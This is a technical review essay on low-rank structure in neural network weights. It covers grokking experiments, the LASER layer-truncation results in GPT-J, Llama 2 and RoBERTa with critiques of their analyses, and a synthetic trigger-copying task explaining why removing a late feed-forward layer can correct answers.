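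*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) provides an example from a different task, in which a two-layer transformer of width 128 tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The three largest singular values of its first-layer query matrix started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0, long after grokking, the largest was 1.24 in one run and the second largest was below 0.001, so the trained matrix was almost exactly rank one. The weight change was still nearly full rank, because it had to cancel the entire initial matrix. Truncating that change to rank 64 would leave uncancelled noise with singular values up to about 0.56, nearly half the size of the trained matrix's only remaining component.

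Two of the arithmetic results fit this explanation less well. When Xu truncated only the output layers' weight changes to rank 64, accuracy stayed above 99%, although this should also have restored some noise. It would have restored less than in the trunk, because it removed only 33 of 97 components from each output layer and no later layer could amplify the error. The large model's result is harder to explain, because it was more accurate than the small model at four of the five weight-decay settings even though rank 64 is only a quarter of its width, which should leave more noise. Its greater width may make it more tolerant of noise, or its learned weights may be larger.

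If truncating the trained matrices to rank 64 still made accuracy collapse, restored noise could not be the cause, and there would be much stronger evidence that the solution is spread over many components.

### What the trajectory directions show

Comparing the 64 components that fail with the five directions that succeed by count alone also exaggerates the contrast. A singular component of a 128-by-128 matrix takes 257 numbers to describe, whereas one trajectory direction contains a number for every weight in the model. In the small model, five directions take about 1.6 million numbers, five times as many as the model itself. Xu's claim that five directions need far fewer parameters can hold only if it leaves out the numbers that define them.

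A single direction would be enough if it pointed from the initial weights to the final ones, because moving the right distance along it would reproduce the trained network exactly, whatever that network had learned. Xu's directions are not quite as favourable, because they have to fit all the checkpoints, not only the last. But they have an advantage over truncating each matrix separately, since a vector that covers the whole model can cancel the initial noise in every matrix at once.

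Training paths may still be unusually simple. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), one direction captured 68% to 83% of the variation in the attention weights during training on single arithmetic tasks. A long random walk in a high-dimensional space would have about 61% of its variation along one direction, but the observed shares exceeded a random-walk baseline by 5 to 20 standard deviations.

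When Xu allowed training steps only along 16 trajectory directions, starting after the network had memorised its examples, none of 12 runs went on to learn the rule, a transition known as grokking. Sixteen random directions also prevented grokking, so the full restriction was too severe to tell much about the trajectory directions in particular. The directions covered only the attention matrices, so the other weights could no longer learn. Under weaker restrictions, favouring the trajectory directions delayed grokking, while favouring random ones hardly affected it. The steps that trajectory analysis treats as minor were apparently important for reaching the solution.

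*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* also contains evidence that the tasks are partly separated in the weights. Xu found the directions in which the loss on one task was most sensitive to changes in the weights, then removed ten of them from the final weight vector. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by no more than one point. Xu describes this as a separation in the network's activations, but the edit was to the weights, so the weights contain task-specific directions. These need not coincide with the singular components of any one matrix.

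### Grokked matrices of low rank

For the most direct comparison, Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, truncated the trained matrices of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 97, one matrix at a time. To avoid relying on accuracy alone, they counted the leading components needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. The 10% refers to the length of the change in all the outputs, taken as one vector, divided by the length of the original outputs.

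The embedding, the unembedding and the two feed-forward matrices needed 8 to 13 components, down from 27 to 53 three thousand steps before test accuracy reached 95%. Keeping random subspaces of the same dimension instead of the leading components gave at most 12.5% accuracy, so the choice of components mattered.

The algorithm explains why so few directions are enough. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, like an hour on a 97-hour clock, so adding numbers becomes adding angles. Each angle takes two coordinates to describe, a cosine and a sine. The network uses about four circles, with the numbers going around each at a different rate, so it needs about eight directions.

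These networks had a weight decay of 1.0, the setting at which truncating weight changes did the most damage in Xu's experiments. By step 4,000, decay alone had reduced the initial weights to 2% of their size. Truncating the weight changes to 13 components would bring back most of this initial noise, even though 13 components of the trained matrix are enough to preserve the solution. Mehendale and Chopra did not run that comparison. Their networks also differed from Xu's in having a single task and a single layer, and truncating every matrix at once could do more harm than truncating one. Their result shows that a grokked transformer can have a low-rank solution, but it does not establish that Xu's networks had one.

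*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) explains Xu's results differently. It argues that training changes the network's outputs in only a few independent ways, but that each involves small adjustments throughout the model. For a generic network, these adjustments would give every matrix a full-rank weight change. It also argues that weight decay suppresses the dominant components and moves important information into the trailing ones. Xu's measurements are compatible with the first argument, but the second is hard to reconcile with the query matrix that shrank to a single component under strong weight decay, or with the transformers that needed only 8 to 13 components.

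Low rank also tends to accompany grokking elsewhere. Yunis found that effective rank fell as test loss dropped, both in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and in a 12-layer classifier of handwritten digits. Neither low rank nor grokking appeared without enough weight decay. But weight decay lowers effective rank by erasing the initial noise, so low rank and grokking could coincide without low rank causing the network to generalise.

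Mehendale and Chopra separated these effects by timing. All 29 of their transformers that grokked had fitted the training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Once the early drop caused by decay was over, the effective rank of the feed-forward input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95% test accuracy, however late that was. Seven networks that memorised without grokking lost 15% to 23% of their effective rank after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in those that grokked.

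Capping a matrix's rank from the start of training did not help networks grok. The cap was imposed by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner matrices. This alters training even when the rank is unrestricted, so each capped network was compared with one whose matrix was also a product but could reach full rank. A cap of 32 on the feed-forward input matrix left the time to grok about the same, and caps of 24 and 16 delayed it. Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking within the training budget, even though most of the caps allowed at least twice the rank of the usual solution.

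*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) found that a penalty encouraging low rank sped up grokking. Its networks normalise their queries and keys, so the size of the query and key matrices does not affect the output. Ordinary weight decay changes only that size and stops being useful once the gradients vanish, while the low-rank penalty keeps changing the relative sizes of the matrices' singular values. The penalty's advantage may therefore come from replacing a regulariser that had stopped working, and the paper leaves the question of causation to future work. In a network without this normalisation, however, Mehendale and Chopra found that a similar penalty delayed grokking from about step 12,700 to step 16,200.

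### A solution that needs nearly every component

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network whose solution was spread across its singular components. It had one hidden layer of 128 units that each squared their input, and it learned the same addition task by minimising squared error. Keeping its outputs within 10% required 122 to 127 of the 128 components of its first weight matrix. They truncated the trained matrix, so uncancelled initial noise cannot explain the result.

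The loss function explains this. For every pair of inputs, the network had to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. Producing such a sharp spike requires waves of all 48 possible frequencies at equal strength, and leaving out one changes the outputs by about 14%. The transformer was instead trained with cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high score for the right answer relative to the others but does not require a perfect spike.

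Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of components needed to preserve this network's outputs stayed at about 122, while the number needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65. Over the same period, the typical margin between the right answer and its closest rival more than quadrupled, so truncation could cause larger errors in the outputs before the network gave a wrong answer. The fall from 110 to 65 therefore doesn't show that the solution moved into the leading components.

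With further training the trend reversed, even though the leading components grew and the margin kept widening.

| First matrix truncated to 65 components | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral energy kept | 81% | 89% |
| Test accuracy after truncation | 99.1% | 57.7% |
| Median margin of the full network | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The full network scored 100% at both points. By the usual measure, the later truncation was more faithful to the original matrix, yet it did far more damage. The squaring in the hidden layer explains why. If t is the part of a unit's input that comes from the leading components and r is the part from the trailing ones, the unit outputs

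(t + r)² = t² + 2tr + r².

Deleting the trailing components removes both 2tr and r², and 2tr grows with t even if r stays the same. The trailing components hardly changed in size during this period, but the typical change in the outputs from removing 2tr nearly doubled, from 0.61 to 1.15, while the margin grew by only 30%. The trailing components became more important because the leading components they interacted with had grown.

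## Rank reduction of single layers in pretrained language models

Truncating a single well-chosen weight matrix in a pretrained language model can raise the model's accuracy, whereas truncation made some small arithmetic networks lose a rule they had learned almost perfectly. Sharma and colleagues reported this gain in December 2023, using a method they called layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). They suggested that the trailing components of some late layers add noise, and that removing them helps the model recall facts it has learned only weakly. Later work has reproduced the gains, but it is much less certain that they show where a model stores facts.

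### Choosing what to truncate

A LASER edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the matrix's full rank to keep. Sharma and colleagues began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and truncated each of the six matrix types in its blocks. The attention matrices could lose much of their rank with little effect in either direction. Truncating early feed-forward matrices did harm, while truncating those from about layer 20 onwards improved the model's answers. For most of the other experiments they therefore searched only the feed-forward matrices:

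1. Set aside 20% of a task's examples for the search.
2. Truncate one feed-forward matrix to a chosen rank, leave the rest of the model intact, and measure accuracy on those examples.
3. Repeat this for both feed-forward matrices in every layer, at ranks from 90% down to 1% of the maximum.
4. Keep the most accurate edit and report its accuracy on the other 80% of the examples.

The seven listed fractions give 392 possible edits for GPT-J. The true number was probably higher, because several of the best-performing edits kept 40% of the rank, a fraction not on the list.

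The main test was CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, with three wordings of each prompt. Cutting the input matrix of GPT-J's last feed-forward layer to 1% of its rank raised the model's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. That should leave 40 of the matrix's 4,096 components, although the paper reports 4.

The improvement came with slightly worse next-token prediction. Truncating an input matrix raised perplexity on the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating an output matrix raised it to 4.9. The probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token therefore fell by about 4% and 2% respectively.

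### Uneven gains

The table shows percent accuracy before and after the best edit for each task, along with GPT-J's loss. Llama 2 is a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and RoBERTa is a smaller, 12-layer model that fills in missing words.

| Task | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J loss | Llama 2 accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 17.3 → 19.3 |
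| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 28.0 → 30.7 |
| HotPotQA (questions combining several facts) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 6.1 → 6.7 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 50.0 → 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning (whether one sentence implies another) | 37.1 → 38.3 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 37.1 → 41.8 |
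| Bios Gender (gender from a short biography) | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 87.5 → 93.7 |
| Bios Profession (one of eight professions) | 75.6 → 82.1 | 4.64 → 4.91 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 64.5 → 72.5 |

GPT-J gained far more on CounterFact than the other two models did, but gained nothing on HotPotQA. Outside language, a small transformer that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, solved 50.67% of its puzzles before truncation and 53% after. Even if there were 1,000 puzzles, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is only weak evidence of an effect.

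The reported scores come from examples that the search never used, so choosing the best of several hundred edits should not inflate them much. But they show the best case for each task, not the usual effect of truncation. The best edits for GPT-J were in layers 7 to 27, depending on the task. In Llama 2, all eight were in the last quarter of the network, whereas five of RoBERTa's eight were in its first four layers. The rule that truncation helps in late layers and hurts in early ones therefore describes GPT-J and Llama 2 better than it describes RoBERTa.

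In six of the 24 comparisons, accuracy rose while the loss got worse. This is possible because the two measures compare the right answer with different alternatives. For Bios Gender, the model is correct if it gives the right word a higher probability than the other choice, out of "male" and "female", however small both probabilities are. The loss depends on the right word's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-J, that probability was typically about 2% before truncation and 1.5% afterwards. The full model may have been biased towards one of the two words in every biography, in which case removing that bias would raise accuracy without adding any knowledge of the people described. Adding a constant to one word's score would test this, but Sharma and colleagues report no such test.

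The epistemic reasoning scores raise a similar doubt. The task has two possible labels, so guessing would score about 50%, yet RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1%. Most likely, each model gave every example the same label, which is correct for 37.1% of them. A model that always gave the other label would score 62.9%. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) later reported exactly 62.9% on this task with GPT-J, and its headline gain is the 24.6-point improvement over the original LASER result. The truncated model may simply have switched from always giving one label to always giving the other. The score of 56.2% on TruthfulQA, which RoBERTa reached before and after truncation and Llama 2 reached only afterwards, may have the same cause.

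### Faster searches and newer models

Sreeram and colleagues, who include Sharma, wanted to avoid testing every matrix. They computed how the loss L would respond to a small change in each singular value:

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ,

where G is the table of the loss's derivatives with respect to the entries of the weight matrix. They call this a single gradient step, but the calculation doesn't change any weights. For each matrix, they added up the negative derivatives among the last twenty components, and then tried truncating only the five matrices with the most negative totals. On CounterFact, this shortlist gave GPT-J the same 24.0% as the full search. On Bios Gender it gave 81.0%, well short of 97.5%.

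The selection rule has the wrong sign as printed. A negative derivative means that the loss falls when the singular value grows, which is a reason to keep the component, but the paper treats it as a reason for deletion. The code may use the opposite convention. If it does not, the score may work because it finds matrices whose trailing components strongly affect the loss in either direction, and its success would be poor evidence that those components are harmful.

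Their other change was to split a matrix's rows into as many as 16 consecutive blocks and truncate each block separately. They reasoned that the rows cluster around several subspaces, each with its own noise. But in a feed-forward input matrix, each row feeds one hidden unit, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change the network's function. Consecutive rows are therefore an arbitrary group, so any benefit from the blocks only weakly supports this reasoning. Using blocks also gave them five times as many edits to choose from.

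Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, choose which matrices to reduce without computing gradients. They average the cosine similarity between every pair of a component's output vectors at different tokens in a text. A single component's output always lies along one direction, so each similarity is 1 or −1, and the average is high when the output keeps the same sign throughout the text. They shortlist matrices whose trailing components have a lower average than the layer's complete output. This made the search about 37 times faster than the original.

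All these methods improved GPT-J by about the same amount once the epistemic task is left out.

| Method | Average gain in points, eight tasks | Average gain without epistemic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original LASER search | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Sreeram and colleagues, blocks with full search | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| Sreeram and colleagues, blocks with gradient shortlist | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, forward passes only | 11.3 | 9.2 |

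Most of the apparent progress since 2023 therefore comes from one small task, where a model could achieve the gain by always giving the same answer. Sreeram and colleagues raised GPT-J's score on this task from 38.3% to 62.6% just by using 100 random examples, instead of the first 20% of the data, to choose the edit. They attribute the difference to noise in the small dataset.

The early results all came from small or old models, which limits how far they generalise. *LASER*, the method's web page, reports an improvement of 5 to 6 points on CounterFact for Phi-1.5, another small model, but warns that truncation does not always help and has no mathematical guarantee. Huang and colleagues report that their version generalises well to models with up to 57 billion parameters, including Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 4. This is the best evidence so far that the effect extends beyond GPT-J, but it concerns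 accuracy on chosen tasks and does not show that the same components play the same role in every model.

In *Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J and Llama 2 on different tasks, with labelled examples in the prompt. They truncated all the attention matrices or all the feed-forward matrices of a layer together, in the first two and last two layers. The last layers tolerated severe truncation, and accuracy sometimes peaked with 99.5% of the rank removed. Equally severe truncation of the first layers reduced accuracy to chance.

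Truncating a single attention matrix in an early layer of GPT-J barely changed accuracy. In classifying film reviews, no truncation beat the full matrix on the validation examples. Halving the matrix's rank left accuracy at 54.13% on a test of whether one sentence implies another, and an extreme truncation raised accuracy on a test of cause and effect from 53% to 54%. Yao and colleagues also found that the best truncation for one task could lower accuracy on another. A component that is noise for film reviews may therefore be useful for another task.

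Other ways of simplifying attention matrices may work better. *TensorLLM* (2025) forces all the attention heads in a layer to share one set of directions. It reports consistent improvements on reasoning benchmarks, and further gains when it also truncates feed-forward matrices. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise stacks the heads' weights into a three-dimensional array before reducing its rank. The small effect of truncating attention matrices in GPT-J may therefore be partly due to treating all the heads as one flat matrix.

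### Rare facts and common words

For each CounterFact prompt, Sharma and colleagues searched the Pile for documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The facts that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation tended to have few such documents. They concluded that truncation makes weakly learned facts accessible.

The chart behind this conclusion groups facts by the number of matching documents: fewer than 50, 50 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. For each group, Sharma and colleagues divide the number of corrected answers by the number that were right before truncation. This ratio is biased towards rare facts because the model initially gets fewer of them right. Suppose truncation corrects 50 answers in a group of 1,000 rare facts and 50 in a group of 1,000 common ones. If the model initially got 50 of the rare facts and 200 of the common ones right, the ratios are 1 and 0.25,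 although truncation helped equally often in both groups. Dividing by the number of initially wrong answers instead gives 5.3% for the rare facts and 6.3% for the common ones, which reverses the order. The document count is also a crude measure, since a text can mention both Danielle Darrieux and French without stating the fact that connects them.

The second analysis used questions that GPT-J answered wrongly before truncation and correctly after it. The matrix was then rebuilt from its trailing components alone. The full model often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the trailing components, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type. Asked for Paul Citroen's native language, the full model answered "the", while the leading components alone produced "Dutch" and the trailing ones "French". For the location of the record label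 Morr Music, the leading components produced "Berlin" and the trailing ones "The".

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two groups of components support conflicting answers, which combine to produce a common word. However, they chose the questions because the leading components answered them correctly and the full matrix didn't, so the comparison was certain to favor the leading components. A fairer test would also run the trailing components alone on questions that the full model answered correctly. If the answers were still correct, the trailing components would also be sufficient for some facts.

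Even for the chosen questions, the common words do not seem to come from the trailing components alone. As Sharma and colleagues added leading components back, the answers changed from wrong names of the right type to common words. A nonlinear function follows a feed-forward input matrix, so the effects of the matrix's leading and trailing components are not additive. The wrong names may have come from other layers, which were intact in every run.

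The scoring also inflates the role of common words. On CounterFact, GPT-J had to produce the answer as its next token, so "the" counted as wrong even if the model would have gone on to write "the German capital" or "the city of Berlin". Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens on the same task, and truncation improved its score by only 2 points. But the one-token limit cannot explain all the gains, because GPT-J could write ten tokens on WikidataQA and still gained 14.1 points.

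Counting an answer as correct if it is among the ten most probable tokens would reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues report such top-10 results, but their labels are unclear. They give a top-10 accuracy of 29.2% after truncating several layers and call this 5.2 points better than the single-layer result of 24.0%, but elsewhere they give 24.0% as the accuracy of the single most probable token. A more direct check would be to ban a short list of common words from the first position in the full model. If that alone raised GPT-J's accuracy to about 24%, the gain from truncation would reflect a change in answer style.

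Sreeram and colleagues partly support this reading. When they chose an edit using only 100 examples, GPT-J scored 23.2% on CounterFact. They argue that 100 examples are enough because the edit adapts the model to the format of the questions, which repeats throughout a dataset, unlike the facts. An edit that changes an answer's format does not necessarily show where the model stores the answer's content.

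### Did the truncated matrix contain the facts?

Sharma and colleagues found that removing a layer completely could give better results than keeping its matrix at full rank, though not as good as truncating it. If a fact becomes available when the whole matrix is gone, the matrix's leading components cannot have been the only place that held the fact. This counts against the first half of a simple interpretation of their results, that rare facts are in the leading components and noise is in the trailing ones. Sharma and colleagues themselves make no specific claim about where facts are stored.

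Truncation could help more than removal even if earlier layers supply most of the answer. For example, suppose that "Dutch" scores 4.0 and "the" scores 3.5 before the last feed-forward layer.

| Last feed-forward layer | Adds to "Dutch" | Adds to "the" | Final scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 and 5.0 | "the" |
| Truncated | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 and 3.7 | "Dutch" |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 4.0 and 3.5 | "Dutch" |

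Truncation gives "Dutch" the widest margin here because the leading components help a little, but "Dutch" was already ahead before this layer. An experimenter could find out how often this happens by checking whether truncating the layer and removing it correct the same questions.

The claim that noise sits in the trailing components also lacks a decisive control. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gain on CounterFact when they set the smallest weights in late feed-forward matrices to zero. That edit does not target trailing singular components, so the benefit may come from weakening a late layer in almost any way. They do not report a random change of equal size, which would have tested this. Yao and colleagues' theoretical explanation does not depend on what the deleted components contain either. For a simplified form of attention, they derive a bound on generalisation error that improves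 as the layer's weights shrink. By their own account, other kinds of pruning might work as well, and judged by the bound alone, dropping a layer entirely would be best.

*Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) passed inputs from a previously learned task through a late feed-forward output matrix in Granite 8B, another language model, and found that the components with the smallest singular values produced the smallest outputs. These components therefore contribute little to the length of the layer's output, but this does not show that they are noise. Xu had found that such directions in the unembedding can still matter greatly for the choice between the leading candidates.

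Truncating the whole model gives a very different result for factual recall. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports results for low-rank compression at one fixed rate that keeps 90% of the parameters. Storing a square matrix in low-rank form with 90% of its original parameters means keeping only about 45% of its rank. Llama 2's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 26.0% to 3.4%, and Llama 3's fell from 29.0% to 3.1%. On a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 67.7%. Choosing the rank of each matrix separately, at the same total size, preserved most of Llama 2's factual accuracy, at 22.1%.

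This collapse shows that trailing components can't be treated as noise throughout a model. It does not show that any one matrix stores facts in its trailing components, because errors that build up across layers may account for much of the collapse. Staats and colleagues attribute some of the conflicting findings about small singular values to fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

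The explanation that best fits the CounterFact results is that some late feed-forward layers raise the scores of common words, and truncation weakens this effect more than it weakens the right answer. The next token in ordinary text is often a common word, so truncation should also make general prediction slightly worse, and perplexity does rise slightly. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) starts from the same contrast between generic words and correct answers and examines how feed-forward and attention layers come to divide these roles.

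## A synthetic recall task that shows why removal can correct an answer

After the words "Madrid is located in", the language model Pythia-1B gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. In *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) truncated the feed-forward input matrix in the last of the model's 16 layers to 1.25% of its rank. The probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

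Part of this rise occurred because probabilities add up to 1, so the 0.539 that "the" and "a" lost together had to go to other words. If all other words had gained in proportion, "Spain" would have reached 0.178 and ranked first, so suppressing the two common words was enough to correct the answer. "Southern" and "northern" ended up close to their proportional values, while "Spain" gained somewhat more than its share.

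The full model also had access to the fact. It continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", and the longer prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" produced "Spain" without truncation.

Chen and colleagues explain the example by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. A distributional association depends only on the last token, as when "the" follows "in" whatever the sentence is about. In-context reasoning, as they use the term, combines several tokens that may be far apart. The later version of their paper is named after this distinction, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They expected feed-forward layers to learn distributional associations and attention layers to learn in-context reasoning, and they built a small task in which the two conflict to test this.

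### A task with a planted distraction

The vocabulary has 65 characters plus one extra symbol, the common token. One of the characters is the trigger. Each training sequence takes four steps to make:

1. Pick one of the 65 characters at random as the right answer for this sequence.
2. Generate text one character at a time, imitating how often characters follow one another in Shakespeare.
3. Whenever the trigger appears, follow it with the right answer half of the time and with the common token the other half.
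4. End the sequence of 256 characters with the trigger. The network must predict what comes next, which is again the right answer or the common token with equal probability.

Suppose the trigger is "q" and the common token is "#". One sequence might contain "qm", "q#" and "qm" again before ending in "q", while the next contains "qt" instead of "qm". The network can learn from the last character alone that "#" often follows "q", but to predict "m", it has to copy that letter from earlier in the sequence.

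The network had two layers, each with attention and a ReLU feed-forward block, and its vectors had 256 entries. The embedding and unembedding kept their random initial values. Chen and colleagues left the common token out of the test sequences, so the right answer was always the character to be copied.

The full network gave the common token a probability of about 0.5, as it had learned to do from its training data. Deleting the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the right character to about 0.98. Deleting the first feed-forward layer instead made the network predict the common token with high probability, so the improvement depended on which feed-forward layer was deleted.

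The deletion removes a correlation that was real in the training data, and it corrects the network only because that correlation is scored as an error in the test. On the training data, the full network is close to ideal, with a loss of about 0.69 per prediction. A network that gives the right character a probability of 0.98 leaves at most 0.02 for the common token, so its loss on the same data would be about 2 or more.

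### What each layer learned

Within about five training steps, the network predicted the common token almost every time. It learned to copy later, and the probability of the common token then settled near one half.

Copying takes two attention layers. The first attends to the previous character, so each position carries a record of the character before it. The second attends from the final trigger to positions whose record contains the trigger, and copies the character there. This second layer also learned to avoid positions that hold the common token. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by first training a network on data without the common token. Its attention went to every position immediately after a trigger, and it began to avoid the common token only when they added that token to the training data.

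There is weaker evidence that the second feed-forward layer stores a *link* from the trigger to the common token. When Chen and colleagues fed the layer each character's embedding in turn, it favoured the common token for all of them. Training required a prediction only after the trigger, so the layer could favour the common token elsewhere without penalty. It may have learned to favour one output whatever the input, instead of learning to associate two tokens.

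The best deletion also depended on the architecture. In the table below, a linear layer is a single matrix without a nonlinear function.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | Deleting the second gives the right character; deleting the first gives the common token |
| ReLU | Linear | Deleting either one helps, the first more |
| Linear | ReLU | Deleting the second helps; deleting the first makes the common token more likely |
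| None | None | Truncating a first-layer attention matrix to 5% of its rank helps a little; 1% ruins performance |

The same task can therefore lead networks to store the common token in different places. Still, removing the last feed-forward layer also improved test accuracy in networks with three to seven layers on a harder task, in which a distractor followed the trigger twice and the right answer only once. When Chen and colleagues trained with Adam, a different optimisation method, truncating the layer's input matrix to 1% of its rank improved the three- and four-layer networks, but the five-layer network failed to train properly.

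### Why the feed-forward layer learns first

To explain the order of learning, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler network with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix, whose outputs add together. Its trainable weights start at zero, its embeddings are at right angles to one another, and each position already carries a record of the previous token. With 65 characters and a noise rate of 0.5, the first training step goes as follows:

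1. Every token starts with a probability of 1/66, or about 0.015.
2. The feed-forward matrix always receives the trigger, and the common token is the answer in half of the sequences. Training raises the common token's score in proportion to 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485. Each ordinary character is the answer in only 0.8% of the sequences, so its score falls slightly.
3. Attention starts by averaging all 256 positions. A given character makes up only about 1/65 of that average, so the push towards the common token is about 65 times weaker in the value matrix, which transforms what attention passes on.
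4. A higher learning rate for the value matrix could compensate, but it would also magnify the random differences between sequences.

The last step is the gradient-noise argument. Let N be the number of characters, α the noise rate and m the number of sequences used for the step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming that the sequences are longer than N, the signal in favour of the common token and its random error are

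feed-forward: α ± 1/√m,

attention: α/N ± (1/(N√m) + 1/m).

The feed-forward signal stands out once m is moderately large, regardless of vocabulary size, but the attention signal does so only when m is large compared with N. In the experiment, m was 512, about eight times N, so dilution alone may have slowed attention more than gradient noise did.

Once the feed-forward matrix predicts the common token at the right rate, it has nothing more to learn about that token. The remaining errors are in predicting the right character for each sequence, which depends on the context. The value matrix then learns to copy characters, and attention learns which positions to attend to. Chen and colleagues prove that a single training step is enough to shift attention towards characters that follow a trigger and, more weakly, away from the common token.

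This second proof assumes unlimited data and a feed-forward matrix that always predicts the common token at exactly the right rate. It also requires a noise rate below about 0.38, which excludes the rate of 0.5 in the main experiment. A related argument about the earliest steps assumes that the common token is rarer in the sequences than ordinary characters. This assumption is awkward because the token stands in for "the", one of the most frequent words in English, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument would give the opposite result if the token were more frequent than ordinary characters.

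Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, studied a modified version of the task beyond the first training steps. In their version, every sequence contains the right answer after a trigger at least once. They proved that suitable one-layer transformers approach the lowest possible loss. The feed-forward layer again learned the common token, and attention learned the right answer. For the version without a common token, they fixed the form of the attention weights in advance and trained only their strengths. They also constructed a case in which ordinary training of the whole attention matrix settles on a different solution, whose cosine similarity with the assumed one is 0.58. The theory therefore shows that this split between attention and the feed-forward layer can work and persist during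 training, but not that unrestricted training always produces it.

### When the common token has its own component

Without feed-forward layers, the attention matrices must handle both the copying and the common token. Chen and colleagues reduce this case to a single matrix W. Attention has already found the right character, and W must turn it into a probability of 1 − α for that character and α for the common token. With two characters, training from zero keeps W in the form

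W = β₁ (1, −1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + β₂ (1, 1, −2)ᵀ(1, 1),

where the three outputs are the two characters and the common token. The two pieces are at right angles, so this is already the SVD, with singular values 2β₁ and √12 |β₂|. The first piece distinguishes the characters. The second treats them alike and only sets the common token's score relative to theirs.

As training continues, β₁ keeps growing and β₂ becomes negative, which keeps the common token at its proper rate. The scores below are for the first character when α = 0.3 and β₁ = 3.

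| | Right character | Other character | Common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the leading component (singular value 6.0) | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Score from the trailing component (singular value 2.5) | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.44 |
| Probability with both | 70% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Probability after truncation to rank one | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |

Truncation removes the only component that favours the common token. Chen and colleagues prove that the token's probability after truncation approaches zero as the full matrix is trained for longer, falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the training time. The proof covers noise rates between 0.2 and 0.4, and their experiments gave the same result for any lower rate.

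With more characters, the common token still has a component to itself, but it need not be the smallest. Chen and colleagues note that this depends on the noise rate when the vocabulary is large. Extending their algebra to N characters shows how restrictive the condition is. Late in training, the singular value for the common token approaches

(N − 1) / √(N + 1)

times that of each of the others. This ratio is 0.58 for two characters, 1 for three and 7.9 for 65. With 65 characters, the common token would therefore end up in the *leading* component, and truncation would keep it while deleting components needed for copying. A very low noise rate can delay this reversal but cannot prevent it when there are more than three characters. Chen and colleagues' own experiment used three characters and a noise rate of 3%, for which the common token's component stays the smallest. Removing that component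 usually lowered the loss over 20 runs.

The rank-one result therefore explains the Madrid example poorly. Pythia has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and assigns "the" a probability of one half. Under those conditions, this simple memory would put "the" in its leading component. The two-layer network is a better model of the example, because the benefit there comes from weakening a late feed-forward layer and does not depend on how that layer's singular values are ordered.

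### Pythia during training

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Chen and colleagues could look for the same order of learning in a real model. They wrote 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". From about step 10 to step 1,000, Pythia-1B consistently predicted "the". The right name started to become more likely after step 500, and the model preferred it after about step 2,000. Within about the first ten steps of training, the model also learned to predict "the" after many other prepositions.

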